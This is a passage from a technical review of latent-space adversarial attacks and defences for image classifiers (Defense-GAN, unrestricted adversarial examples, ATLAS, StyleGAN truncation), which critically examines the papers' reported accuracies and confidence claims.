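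They train a separate generator for each class, so they have a better argument than Zhao and colleagues that the true class stays the same. A search that starts from a photograph of a woman can reach only images from a generator trained on photographs of women. The argument weakens when the search leaves the region where the generator works well. With ε at 0.5, about half of the altered faces had visible flaws, and the digit searches reached parts of latent space on which the generators had never been trained.

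Predictions flipped more easily for freshly generated faces than for reconstructed photographs. For the ordinary classifier, the average distance needed was 0.068 for generated faces and 0.091 for reconstructions. Buzhinsky and colleagues suggest that generated images look worse, so the classifier starts out less confident about them. This would fit the idea that low confidence means a nearby decision boundary, but they give no confidence figures to test it. Their classifiers were also small, with about 300,000 adjustable weights and at most ten classes.

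### Searching for a pair of codes

A generator can also serve as a defence. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaces every incoming image with the closest picture that a GAN can make and classifies that picture instead. It finds the picture by inversion, with 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting codes. The generator was trained only on clean images, so it should fail to reproduce an attacker's noise. One classifier labelled 99.7% of clean digits correctly, but only 21.7% after a one-step pixel attack. With the defence, accuracy under the same kind of attack was 98.8%, even though the attacker knew everything about the defence.

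With Defense-GAN, reported accuracy was lower when the attacker had to attack a substitute (91% to 93%) than when the attacker had access to the classifier. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list this reversal among the signs that a defence only hides the gradient from the attacker. A direct attack on Defense-GAN has to trace the gradient back through all the steps of the inversion, and after so many steps the gradient is of little use.

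Athalye and colleagues avoided the inversion by searching the latent space. Starting from the code of a real digit x, they minimised

‖G(z) − x‖² + c × loss(G(z))

where the loss is small when the classifier is wrong and c sets the balance between the two aims. This found a misclassified picture on the generator's surface for every digit, at nearly one and a half times the distance that a pixel attack needed against the undefended classifier. A perfect inversion would return each of these pictures unchanged, and the defence would fail completely. The real inversion is imperfect. It returned slightly different pictures, which the classifier read correctly, so the attack failed. A second attack worked in pixel space and pretended, when computing gradients, that the inversion changes nothing. It left Defense-GAN with 55% accuracy.

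Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, had independently proposed almost the same defence, with one addition: it rejects any image that lies farther than η from the closest picture that the inversion can find. They then asked how bad an attack on such a defence could be. Suppose that x is a real image, that x′ is an attacked version at most ε away, and that the defence accepts both and replaces them with G(z) and G(z′). A straight route is never longer than a detour, so

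‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ ‖G(z) − x‖ + ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − G(z′)‖ ≤ η + ε + η = 2η + ε.

Every successful attack on the defended classifier therefore leaves behind two generated pictures, at most 2η + ε apart, that the classifier treats differently. The attacker can look for such pairs directly:

find z and z′ that maximise the difference between the classifier's outputs for G(z) and G(z′), with ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε.

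If no such pair of images existed, the defence would be safe against every change of size ε. A gradient search that finds none does not prove this, because it may have missed one. Ilyas and colleagues call the search "overpowered" because the pair it finds may lie far from any real image, so finding one does not prove that an attack exists.

In the 2017 version of the paper, the pairs did not fool the complete defence, again because the inversion returned slightly different pictures. In a 2019 revision, Ilyas and colleagues tied the search to real test digits and cut Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%, or 5% under its original settings. They ran the attack several times, each time with a different tolerance for inversion error. According to Morlock and Wang (2020) in *MAD-VAE*, a digit counted as correct only if the classifier read it correctly in every run. This scoring is reasonable because an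 attacker needs to succeed only once.

Morlock and Wang ran the same attack on Defense-VAE, a similar defence with an autoencoder in place of the GAN. Defense-VAE kept at least 96.3% accuracy under six pixel attacks but only 33.5% under the pair search. They doubt that all of these flips are errors, because the attack often turned a digit into a recognisable digit of another class. The two pictures in their printed example are 3.82 apart with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, equivalent to changing every pixel by 14% of the range from black to white. Athalye and colleagues needed an average distance of only 1.45 to fool an undefended digit classifier. The bound 2η + ε makes the problem worse, because it is always larger than the pixel budget ε and so leaves more room for the true class to change. Morlock and Wang do not count how often it did, so nobody knows how much of the fall to 3% is real errors.

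Ilyas and colleagues also added the pairs to adversarial training, with a penalty whenever the classifier's outputs for the two pictures differed. Accuracy on digits rose from 91.88% to 96.26% under projected gradient descent, a standard pixel-space attack that takes many small gradient steps. Errors fell by more than half. This result is better evidence than the 3%, because the test used small pixel changes, which rarely alter what a digit is.

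### Confident and contradictory answers about the same face

The pair search on CelebA comes closest to a result about confidence. The classifier labeled 64 × 64 face images as female or male, and a GAN generated the images from codes of 128 numbers. After 10,000 steps, 93% of the pairs met the distance limit, which allows a typical difference of about 1% of the pixel range. In 57% of those pairs, the classifier labeled the two faces differently.

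Two pictures this similar must have the same correct label, so at least one of the two answers is wrong. Often the face was ambiguous, with features of both sexes, and the mistake was the classifier's high confidence. Ilyas and colleagues write that the classifier's probabilities were close to 0 or 1 even for faces that people found hard to classify. They print example pairs but no table of confidences. They report an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, of 2.47. A pair would have about that divergence if the classifier called one face female with 94% confidence and the other male with 94% confidence.

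After training on such pairs, the average fell to 0.08, about the value for a change from 60% "female" to 60% "male". The search still produced different labels for 22% of the pairs, but the classifier now tended to assign those labels with low confidence. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at 97%. The high confidence on ambiguous faces therefore came from how the classifier had been trained, and further training could largely remove it.

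However, the search chooses both faces, so it naturally ends up where the output changes fastest. It doesn't start from a photograph that the classifier labels with 99% confidence, so it doesn't measure how far such a photograph is from being misclassified. The paper reports some confidences for real photographs, but these are for a pixel attack. In the examples shown, the undefended classifier's confidence in the correct gender was only 0% to 8% after the attack, so its confidence in the wrong one was at least 92%. With the defence, its confidence in the correct gender was 99%.

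### When the inversion changes the prediction

The defence lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks. This table gives the accuracy of the gender classifier in the revised version of *The Robust Manifold Defense*, where pixel values run from −1 to 1.

| Input | No defence | Inversion | Inversion and training on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| Pair search | 0% | 0% | 90% |
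| Projected gradient descent, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 70% | 84% |
| Projected gradient descent, ε = 0.1 | 0% | 62% | 75% |

(The paper contradicts itself about the second row. Its text still states that the pairs did not change the defended classifier's answers, while the table has them reducing its accuracy to 0%.)

The first row shows that converting photographs to codes and back lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points, so at least 13% of the photographs lost a correct label before any search began. An attacker who compares the decoded picture's label with the original photograph's would count all of these as flips at almost no latent distance.

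Zhao and colleagues make this comparison. Their algorithm stores the label of the real image x and never checks that the reconstruction G(I(x)) receives the same one. If it doesn't, the first ring is likely to contain a "flip" less than 0.01 away, which reflects the quality of the inverter and is little evidence about the classifier. Such cases would also lower the average distance, perhaps more so for weak classifiers, whose predictions probably change more easily. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and latent distance. The paper does not report how often reconstructions kept their label, although it mentions that adjusting the inverter's code further improved the altered images.

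Buzhinsky and colleagues check whether their classifiers still label images correctly after reconstruction. The classifiers labelled 94% to 98% of reconstructed faces correctly, about the same as for the original photographs. These figures somewhat overstate the quality of the reconstructions, because each photograph is reconstructed with the generator for its true class. Even a poor reconstruction of a woman's face comes from a generator trained only on women, which may explain why the ordinary classifier did slightly better on reconstructions (98.4%) than on photographs (97.5%). The generators were worse for scenes, and the classifiers mislabelled between 3% and 8% of those reconstructions before the search began.

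A closer inversion is not always better for a defender. Samangouei and colleagues found that more gradient steps improved accuracy on clean digits, but that beyond some point the generator also began to reproduce the attacker's noise. For an attacker who wants to claim to have overturned a confident prediction, a closer inversion can only help. None of the papers describing these searches gives the classifier's starting confidence on either the photograph or its reconstruction.

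## Searching a generator for misclassified images from scratch

Searching around a real photograph requires inverting it first, and a poor inversion can change the classifier's prediction before the search starts. An attacker who doesn't need a particular photograph can skip inversion. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) condition a generator on a class, then search its latent codes for an image that people assign to that class but the classifier does not. In their example, instead of putting stickers on an existing stop sign, an attacker could manufacture a new one, perhaps with a different font or size, that drivers recognise but the classifier misclassifies.

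They call such a picture an unrestricted adversarial example, which they define as any realistic image that people and the classifier label differently. The definition doesn't require the image to be an altered version of another, so an ordinary test photograph that the classifier gets wrong also counts.

### Fixing the class and searching the codes

The generator comes from an auxiliary classifier GAN and takes a class as well as a code. G(z, 3) should be a picture of a 3 for every code z, while the code determines details such as slant and thickness. During training, an extra classifier predicts the class of each picture, and the generator learns to produce pictures that this classifier assigns to the intended class.

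To get a picture of class s that the attacked classifier labels t, the attacker draws a random starting code z⁰ and follows the gradient to minimise

−ln f(t) + λ₁ × average of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ × ln c(s)

Here f(t) is the probability that the attacked classifier gives to the wrong class t for the picture G(z, s), so −ln f(t) falls as the classifier becomes more confident in its error. The middle term penalizes each number in the code only for the distance it moves beyond ε. Without this term, the search might end at the same picture every time. In the last term, c(s) is the probability that the GAN's extra classifier gives to the intended class. This term should help keep the picture in that class, as long as the two classifiers don't tend to make the same mistakes. For an untargeted attack, the attacker replaces f(t) with the highest probability of any class other than s.

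The loss heavily penalizes moving the code beyond its free range. With λ₁ at 50, moving every number in the code 0.1 beyond that range adds 5 to the loss, whereas raising the probability of the wrong class from 1% to 99% subtracts only 4.6. The intended class is less well protected. Song and colleagues set λ₂ to 0 in all their experiments on handwritten digits, so they relied on the generator alone to draw the right digit. *AT-GAN* (2019) adds that the extra classifier can't guarantee a realistic picture even when the loss includes it, so people still have to check the results.

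After 100 to 500 steps, the program keeps the picture if the attacked classifier gives it the wrong label. Otherwise it starts again from a new random code. The paper reports no confidence figures for the pictures the program keeps. The classifier probably assigns high confidence to many of the wrong labels, because the program continues to reduce the loss after the label changes.

### Tests on classifiers built to resist pixel attacks

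Song and colleagues paid crowd workers to label the images. Five workers saw each image and chose a class, or "N/A" if it didn't look legitimate or didn't fit any class. The majority vote became the true label. On real handwritten digits, the majority vote matched the official label 99.6% of the time.

Song and colleagues first attacked two certified digit classifiers, which come with a method for proving that no pixel change within a given limit can alter the prediction for a particular image. For the stronger classifier, the method proves this for 94.2% of test digits, with changes of up to a tenth of the range from black to white. The team generated 1,000 untargeted pictures of each digit for each classifier. People saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the pictures made against the weaker classifier and 88.8% of those made against the stronger one. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the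 proofs still hold, because they only concern small changes to existing images.

A pixel attack with a large enough budget can also defeat certified classifiers, but the changes become visible. Song and colleagues raised the budget until a pixel attack succeeded about as often as their generator attack, which took changes of 0.31 and 0.2 of the brightness range. When shown an attacked digit beside a real one, people picked out the digits from the pixel attack 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the generated digits 76.8% and 78.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the generated digits were harder to spot but still clearly distinguishable from real ones.

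The targeted tests used classifiers that had been trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. The photographs came from SVHN, a set of house numbers seen from the street, and CelebA, a set of faces that the classifier labels as female or male. In the table, "added noise" marks the version of the attack that also slightly changes the generated picture's pixels.

| Images | Accuracy on real images | Pixel attack succeeds | Latent search succeeds | Latent search with added noise |
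|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| House numbers | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| Faces | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The table's two success rates for digits measure different things, so they do not show that the latent search is eight times as effective as the pixel attack. The pixel attack's 10.4% is the share of real digits it flipped. The latent search's 85.2% is the share of its finished pictures in which people saw the intended digit, after the program had discarded every picture that the classifier did not label as the attacker wanted. A much more robust classifier could produce the same 85.2% after many more restarts. The number of restarts would show how hard the classifier was to fool, but the paper does not report it.

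A more informative test is whether the pictures also fool other classifiers. Song and colleagues took the digits made against the adversarially trained network, kept those that people had confirmed, and gave them to other classifiers. A network of the same design with ordinary training labelled 95.1% of them correctly, and two networks of another design labelled 92.7% and 93.7% correctly. These results support the workers' votes and suggest that the errors are largely specific to the network the search targeted. The two certified classifiers were less accurate, at 77.1% and 84.3%, and added noise reduced the stronger one to 63.0%.

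*Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that defending a classifier by training it on pictures like these makes it less accurate on clean images. This may be because some of the pictures don't show the class the generator was supposed to draw.

### How often did the generator draw the intended class?

In Song and colleagues' targeted tests without added noise, people disagreed with the intended class for 9% to 16% of the pictures. Against the certified classifiers, people confirmed more than 96% of the intended 8s but only 48.3% and 57.3% of the intended 1s, so they would not recognise about half of the "errors" on 1s as errors. The rate may be lower for 1s because a 1 has so few strokes that a small addition makes it a 7 or an unreadable mark.

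The majority vote also hides disagreement among the workers. All five agreed on about 40% to 55% of the pictures, depending on the dataset, and a three-to-two vote was enough for an attack to count as a success. If the workers disagreed about a picture, a classifier that gives it the minority's label has made a more forgivable mistake than one that misreads a plain 3, although high confidence would be wrong in both cases.

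Searching for disagreements between the intended class and the predicted label makes this problem worse, because the generator can cause them by drawing the wrong class. Suppose a generator draws the wrong digit for one code in 100, and a classifier misreads one clear digit in 100. Among random pictures, roughly half of the disagreements will be the generator's mistakes. If the classifier improves to one misreading in 1,000, the generator's share rises to about 10 in 11. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites a human study by Riccio and Tonella which similarly found that artificial inputs that made a system fail were more likely to be invalid when the system was high-quality.

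Song and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to think the classifier is at fault. For a linear function with random, independent weights, they bound how far the outputs can move, on average, when each input changes slightly. The bound grows with the number of inputs and shrinks with the number of outputs. A generator turns a few latent numbers into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores, so a small change to the latent numbers should change the classifier's scores more than the picture. They present this only as a possible explanation under strong assumptions. The argument also has two other gaps. A looser upper bound for the classifier does not prove that its scores move more, and a small average change per pixel can still add the one stroke that turns a digit into another. The workers' votes are much better evidence that the classifier is at fault.

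In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of misclassified picture: valid with the intended label, valid with a different label, and showing no class in the task. They searched the latent spaces of variational autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models, and 364 people judged the results. The simpler generators were good enough for digits. On more complex photographs, diffusion models produced up to 80% more pictures that were valid and kept the intended label.

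Diffusion models are also easier to steer. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) explain in *NatADiff* that steering a GAN often degrades its pictures, whereas there is a sound theoretical basis for steering a diffusion model at every denoising step. An earlier method, AdvDiff, adds the attacked classifier's gradient at each step. Collins and colleagues found that this steering barely changed the pictures, so it amounted to an ordinary pixel attack on a generated picture. They therefore average the classifier's logits over transformed copies of the picture, which weakens fragile pixel patterns, and steer towards the overlap between the true class and the wrong one.

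The overlap resembles real test errors. For example, a classifier that has learned to associate sharks with the sea may misclassify a photograph of a shark lying on sand. But steering towards the overlap also adds features of the wrong class to the picture, and the more it adds, the less obvious the correct label becomes.

### An evolutionary search that rewards ambiguity

*Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) searches without gradients. The search starts with 50 random codes for handwritten digits and 100 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Over 400 generations, the program selects high-scoring codes, splices pairs of them together and adds random changes. The generator always receives the same intended class k.

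They compare two scores, known as fitness functions, which the search tries to raise:

f₁ = 1 − p₁

f₂ = 1 − (p₁ − p₂) + 1 − p(k)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the classifier's highest and second-highest probabilities, and p(k) is the probability of the intended class. So f₁ rewards low confidence in every class, while f₂ rewards a near tie between the top two classes and a low probability for the intended class.

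Both functions reward ambiguity more than confident error. For a picture meant as a 3, f₂ is 0 if the classifier labels it "3" with 100% confidence and 1 if it labels it "9" with 100% confidence. An even split between "3" and "9" scores 1.5, and an even split between "5" and "9" scores 2, the maximum. With f₁, a fully confident error scores 0, the same as a fully confident correct answer. The search came across the confident errors in the results while moving towards ambiguous pictures.

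Nesmachnow and Toutouh stored every image generated during the search and counted how many the classifier mislabelled. The mislabelled share was 24% with f₁ and 35% with f₂ for digits, and 58% and 75% for CIFAR-10. For the digit and the object with the most errors, they also broke the errors down by final confidence.

| Intended class | Fitness function | All errors | Ending confidence above 50% | Ending confidence above 90% |
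|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | f₁ | 58,512 | 44,338 | 8,419 |
| 3 | f₂ | 108,399 | 102,542 | 22,976 |
| Airplane | f₁ | 305,578 | 83,295 | 26,077 |
| Airplane | f₂ | 358,333 | 265,744 | 103,491 |

With f₂, 21% of the errors on 3s and 29% of those on airplanes ended with confidence above 90%. The paper's sample images make the errors look more confident than most of them were, since nearly all the samples have wrong labels with 96% to 99% confidence. More than 70% of the very confident errors on 3s were labeled "9", and over 60% of those on airplanes were labeled "bird" or "cat".

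The search also produced many pictures that the classifier labelled correctly, but by a narrow margin. Among the digits, the two highest probabilities were within 0.1 of each other for 56,796 correctly labelled pictures with f₁ and 33,265 with f₂. Nesmachnow and Toutouh also count these as a kind of successful attack, although the labels are still correct and a system that refers uncertain cases to a person would catch them.

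The headline rates of 35% and 75% are shares of pictures, not of attempts. Successful codes survive and produce similar offspring, so a single weakness may account for thousands of the errors. A more useful comparison gives two search methods equal effort. The evolutionary search found about 28% more errors on digits, and 36% more on CIFAR-10, than a local search that restarted whenever it got stuck. However, Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could correctly classify all the pictures, well over a million for each dataset, but describe no labelling study to support this. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the pictures confidently classified as "9" were in fact good 9s.

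### From single failures to regions of failure

A collection of errors doesn't show how much of the latent space makes a classifier fail or whether the errors have anything in common. *ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, October 2026) proposed mapping the whole set of codes that make the classifier give a chosen wrong answer. Its method, ATLAS, holds the class fixed, as Song and colleagues did, and searches the codes within a box around the centre of the latent space.

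For each code, the score is

logit of the target class − highest logit of any other class

The score is negative when another class has a higher logit than the target, zero at a tie, and positive when the classifier predicts the target. The attacker can compute it from the output probabilities alone, because the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

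Decoding a code and classifying the resulting image uses one query. To avoid testing every code, ATLAS trains a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts any code's score and how uncertain that prediction is. Early predictions are poor, so ATLAS sets aside some uniformly random codes, compares their true scores with the predictions, and trains another model on the differences. It then subtracts the predicted error from the surrogate's output. Gibson and colleagues tested this on mathematical functions with known high-scoring regions. On one with 100 inputs, the surrogate's F1 score, which combines how much of the region it finds with how often the points it identifies belong there, rose from 0.003 to 0.288 when they used 50 of 650 queries for correction. Using too many queries for correction left too few for the search.

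ATLAS then divides its remaining queries between two kinds of small box in the latent space. Boundary boxes, where the surrogate predicts a score near zero or its prediction is very uncertain, help to locate the edge of the region. Interior boxes, where the surrogate predicts positive scores, fill the region with examples. Both are necessary. On the same 100-input function, querying only boundary boxes put just 1.5% of queries inside the region. Querying only interior boxes put 90.9% there, but left the surrogate almost useless for predicting where the rest of the region was. An even split put half of the queries inside and gave the best surrogate of the three.

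For images, Gibson and colleagues attacked five classifiers. They chose 20 pairs of an intended class and a target class for each classifier, and allowed 650 queries per pair. The table gives the share of pairs for which a method found at least one error, with the average number of errors per pair in brackets. NES and SignHunter are older attacks that estimate a direction of improvement from queries alone.

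| Classifier | ATLAS | Uniform random sampling | NES | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, standard | 95% (174) | 26% (1) | 75% (226) | 100% (255) |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95% (72) | 60% (5) | 65% (94) | 100% (257) |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 100% (203) | 85% (11) | 95% (283) | 100% (307) |
| ImageNet, standard | 85% (86) | 60% (19) | 90% (176) | 95% (184) |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 100% (115) | 55% (15) | 85% (145) | 85% (195) |

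(The 26% can't be a share of exactly 20 pairs, since each pair is worth 5%. Five successes in 19 pairs would give it.)

Random sampling provides a baseline, which the evolutionary study lacks. On the standard ImageNet classifier, about 3% of random codes produced the chosen wrong answer. Frequent errors are unsurprising, since that classifier is right on only 76% of ordinary photographs and the adversarially trained one on 55%. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ATLAS found more errors in the adversarially trained classifier than in the standard one, so training to resist small pixel changes evidently did little to remove the latent regions that produce misclassified images.

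SignHunter usually found more errors than ATLAS, but its errors were tightly clustered. Gibson and colleagues measured this by dividing the average distance from each error to its nearest neighbour by the average distance between all pairs. The ratio was 0.24 to 0.31 for SignHunter and 0.55 to 0.65 for ATLAS, so ATLAS's errors were more evenly spread. ATLAS is a slow way to find just one error. On digits, it typically needed 164 queries, compared with 36 for a competing method that stops at its first success.

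Seeing many errors together may reveal their cause. Gibson and colleagues saw open ocean in every picture that was meant as a stingray but that the classifier labelled "great white shark", and concluded that the classifier probably relies on the ocean. Testing this requires a comparison with the stingrays that the classifier gets right. Stingrays live in the sea, so the generator presumably draws ocean around those too. If those pictures contain just as much water, the water does not explain the error.

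The paper reports no human labelling either. Gibson and colleagues describe the digits and CIFAR-10 pictures as looking like their intended classes. But the ImageNet pictures that the adversarially trained classifier labelled "goldfish" contain petals, feathers and bird parts alongside orange colouring and fin-like shapes, and it is not obvious what people would call them.

### Depth and ending confidence

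Inside a failure region, the ATLAS score is the margin in favour of the wrong class. Gibson and colleagues call a latent code deep if this score is high, so depth corresponds to the classifier's final confidence in the wrong class. At the region's boundary, the target class ties with another, so its probability can't exceed 50%. A search that collects only boundary points therefore finds mostly low-confidence errors, and it has to enter the interior to find high-confidence ones.

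How depth converts to confidence depends on the number of classes. With ten classes, a score of 6.9 means a confidence between 99.1% and 99.9%. With 1,000 classes, the same score can mean anything from about 50% to 99.9%, because the 998 classes behind the runner-up may together hold a large share of the probability. Like any margin, depth also does not measure distance.

The experiments on known functions suggest that random sampling can miss the highest-scoring points. On one function with 100 inputs, about a third of the points that ATLAS found in the region scored higher than all 50,000 points drawn at random from the same region. If classifiers behave similarly, an auditor who samples failures at random will underestimate how confident the classifier is in its worst mistakes.

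For images, Gibson and colleagues report only how evenly the scores spread over 20 intervals, rated from 0 to 1. ATLAS had the most even spread on four of the five classifiers, and its ratings across all five ranged from 0.61 to 0.86. Its errors therefore vary in depth, but the paper doesn't report their final confidences, so it doesn't establish that any reached 99%.

### Errors without a starting confidence

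*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines an unrestricted adversarial example more strictly than Song and colleagues do. The classifier must have labelled an original image correctly, and people must give the altered image the same label as the original. The definition excludes images made from scratch because they have no original for comparison. For the same reason, a misclassified image made from scratch does not demonstrate a flip. If people see a 3 and the classifier answers "9" with 99% confidence, the classifier is confidently wrong, but there is no evidence that it ever confidently answered "3".

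The evolutionary search and ATLAS begin with many random codes, so they have no natural starting picture, but other searches of generated images do. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) describes an experiment that generates pictures with a diffusion model, discards those the classifier already gets wrong, and then changes the starting noise of the remaining 1,179 within a fixed limit, so each success is a flip in the strict sense. Maryam and colleagues also require a correct prediction at the start, but their search stops at the first wrong label, where the two leading classes may be almost tied.

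Song and colleagues also started each search from a picture, the one decoded from z⁰. The classifiers were accurate, so they probably labeled most of these pictures correctly, and the penalty for moving away from z⁰ discouraged the search from going far. The program never checks the starting label, so some searches may have begun with a picture that the classifier already got wrong. The program already runs the classifier on the starting picture to compute the first gradient step, so recording the starting confidence would have required no extra queries.

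## Flipping a correct prediction by changing a generated image's style or attributes

To try to change a correct prediction, a tester can generate an image, check that the classifier labels it correctly, and then adjust a few of the generator's settings. StyleGAN, a family of GANs, suits this well. It converts a random code, z, into a second code, w, which it feeds separately into each layer of the network that generates the image. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) prefers StyleGAN because a change in w tends to alter one visible feature at a time. Features are harder to change separately in ordinary GANs and diffusion models.

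### Pulling a code towards the average

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, flip predictions with truncation, a setting that StyleGAN users normally adjust for picture quality. It replaces the code w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where w̄ is the generator's average code and ψ is a number from 0 to 1. At ψ = 1 the code stays where it is, and at ψ = 0.5 it moves halfway to the average. Codes near the average usually give cleaner and more typical pictures, but less varied ones.

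The first-flip search draws a random code, generates a picture of the intended class at ψ = 1 and skips the code if the classifier gives any other label. It then lowers ψ in steps, which moves the code in a straight line toward the average, and redraws the picture at each step until the label changes. One of the paper's schedules has nine levels between 1 and 0.5, so a code would need at most nine queries. The search uses no gradients and has no target.

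Lowering ψ typically raises the classifier's confidence, but some codes pass through another class's region as they move towards w̄. The average may also contribute. The formula has a single w̄, and if that is an average over all ten classes, truncation pulls a 4 towards a blend of every digit, which makes it less recognizable as a 4.

Merabishvili and colleagues use the term "target revelation" for their observation that classes with almost no probability at ψ = 1 sometimes become likely predictions at lower values. In an invented example, a picture of a 4 has logits of 8 for "4", 3 for "9" and 2 for "7", so the classifier gives "4" a probability of 99.1% and the runner-up, "9", 0.7%. If truncation changes the logits to 5, 3 and 5.5, the classifier predicts "7" with 59% confidence. A search that chose the runner-up as its target at the start would have targeted "9".

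*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) describes how Mimicry, the testing framework that the paper builds on, picks the second most probable class as its target at the start and blends the starting code towards a code for that class. Merabishvili and colleagues' other method, style mixing, also blends codes, but it truncates both of them and tries several rival classes. It looks for the smallest amount of blending that flips the label while the picture stays similar to the starting one.

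### Flips on digits, clothes and small photographs

The tests used small classifiers for handwritten digits, Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. Each search aimed for 25 flips. Two assessors then judged whether each flipped picture was a valid example of its intended class. They did not know how the picture was made or what the classifier had predicted, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

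The table gives the number of valid flips out of 25 and the number of codes the search went through to find them. The percentage is the first number divided by the second. "Adaptive" means the program chooses ψ separately for each code.

| Search | Digits | Clothes | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style mixing, no truncation | 11 from 504 (2.2%) | 23 from 431 (5.3%) | 13 from 275 (4.7%) |
| Style mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20 from 455 (4.4%) | 24 from 392 (6.1%) | 17 from 158 (10.8%) |
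| Style mixing, adaptive | 15 from 161 (9.3%) | 22 from 169 (13.0%) | 13 from 255 (5.1%) |
| First-flip | 19 from 499 (3.8%) | 25 from 93 (26.9%) | 16 from 266 (6.0%) |

(The paper calls these percentages fault rates and defines them as the share of valid pictures that the classifier gets wrong, but the printed figures match valid flips per code.)

Merabishvili and colleagues conclude that first-flip is the most efficient way to find faults. That is true for clothes, where more than a quarter of the codes gave a valid flip. But adaptive mixing did better for digits, and several mixing settings with a fixed ψ did better for CIFAR-10. The samples are also small. For digits, ψ = 0.6 gave only three more valid flips than ψ = 0.5 (20 against 17).

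Truncation reduces variety. On digits, the average visual difference between valid pictures fell from 0.194 without truncation to 0.143 at ψ = 0.5. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a general difficulty of this kind. Latent methods can keep test pictures more plausible than direct changes to the input can, but they still have to trade control over the search against the variety of failures and closeness in meaning to the starting picture.

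Merabishvili and colleagues accept a starting picture only if the classifier labels it correctly, its confidence reaches a set minimum, and its two highest probabilities are far enough apart, but they don't state the thresholds. When a picture fails, the adaptive method lowers ψ until it passes, and the paper calls the resulting code "salvaged". Salvaged codes tend to lie close to a decision boundary, which makes them easy to flip, and they account for 12 of the 15 valid flips that adaptive mixing found on digits. Much of the method's efficiency therefore seems to come from predictions that were already uncertain, which are the least useful for judging what happens to a 99% prediction.

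The paper reports the classifier's labels for one latent code from start to flip. At ψ = 1 the classifier gave the intended digit, but people did not accept the image as a valid example. At ψ = 0.55 they did accept it, and the classifier switched to another digit. This is a real error, but it hardly counts as overturning a correct prediction, because the starting image was not valid. Another code does start as a valid image and flips under truncation alone. The paper's text gives no starting or ending confidence for either code. First-flip stops at the first wrong label, so the ending confidence may often be low, as with the evolutionary search that rewarded near ties.

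The question the assessors answered was better than asking whether a picture looks handwritten, because it tied the picture to a class, but it was also leading. An assessor who had just read "4" could accept a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 as a valid 4, and might also have accepted it as a valid 9 if asked about that class instead.

### Attribute sliders

In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues made visible changes to faces to fool a classifier that labelled CelebA photographs as female or male with 99.7% accuracy. They used Fader Networks, autoencoders with sliders that change attributes such as glasses or age while keeping the rest of the face fixed. The attacker encodes a real photograph, then uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the sliders until the label changes. The attack finds separate slider settings for each face, whereas LatentPoison applied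 the same smile vector to every face.

On 500 test photographs, moving a single slider cut accuracy to 52% for glasses, 35% for age and 14% for nose shape. Moving three sliders at once cut it to between 1% and 3%. This is consistent with the linear classifier, where the distance to a flipped prediction shrinks as the attacker gains directions to move in. Joshi and colleagues saw the same trend on artificial data, where they could set the number of directions exactly.

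They don't report starting confidence, but at 1% accuracy, only about five of the 500 faces kept their correct label. If more than five started at 99% confidence or above, which is very likely for such an accurate classifier, then some of those confident predictions must have flipped, and probably most of them did.

Joshi and colleagues also tried ten random slider settings per face and kept the worst result. With three sliders, accuracy stayed between 81% and 89%, so the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction can explain only a small part of the errors. The results for a second editor, AttGAN, are less clear. With five attributes, random settings cut accuracy to 33%, while the gradient search cut it only to 70%, probably because the search got stuck.

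The paper's comparison with pixel attacks is weak. Joshi and colleagues let those attacks change each pixel by up to 1.74, the largest change their own edits had made. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they commonly do for such generators, that is 87% of the range and permits almost any picture. The best pixel attack brought the classifier's accuracy to 0%, but a one-step attack left it at 91.6%, which suggests that the one-step attack was unsuited to such large changes.

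### Changing style and noise directly

In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) altered StyleGAN's internal settings instead of named attributes. In a bedroom generator, the style values in the first layers control the camera's viewpoint, those in the middle layers the furniture, and those in the last layers the colours and materials. Separate noise inputs control fine detail. The attack computes the gradient of the classifier's loss and uses it to move every style or noise value by a small fixed amount, much as Goodfellow and colleagues did with the pixels of the panda image. It repeats this until the classifier is wrong.

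Poursaeed and colleagues found that aiming for the class the classifier rated least likely was more effective, even when any wrong label would count as success. On LSUN pictures of scenes and objects, the attack took an average of 3.7 steps when it changed the noise and 6.8 when it changed the style. The paper doesn't report confidences, and the attack stops as soon as it succeeds.

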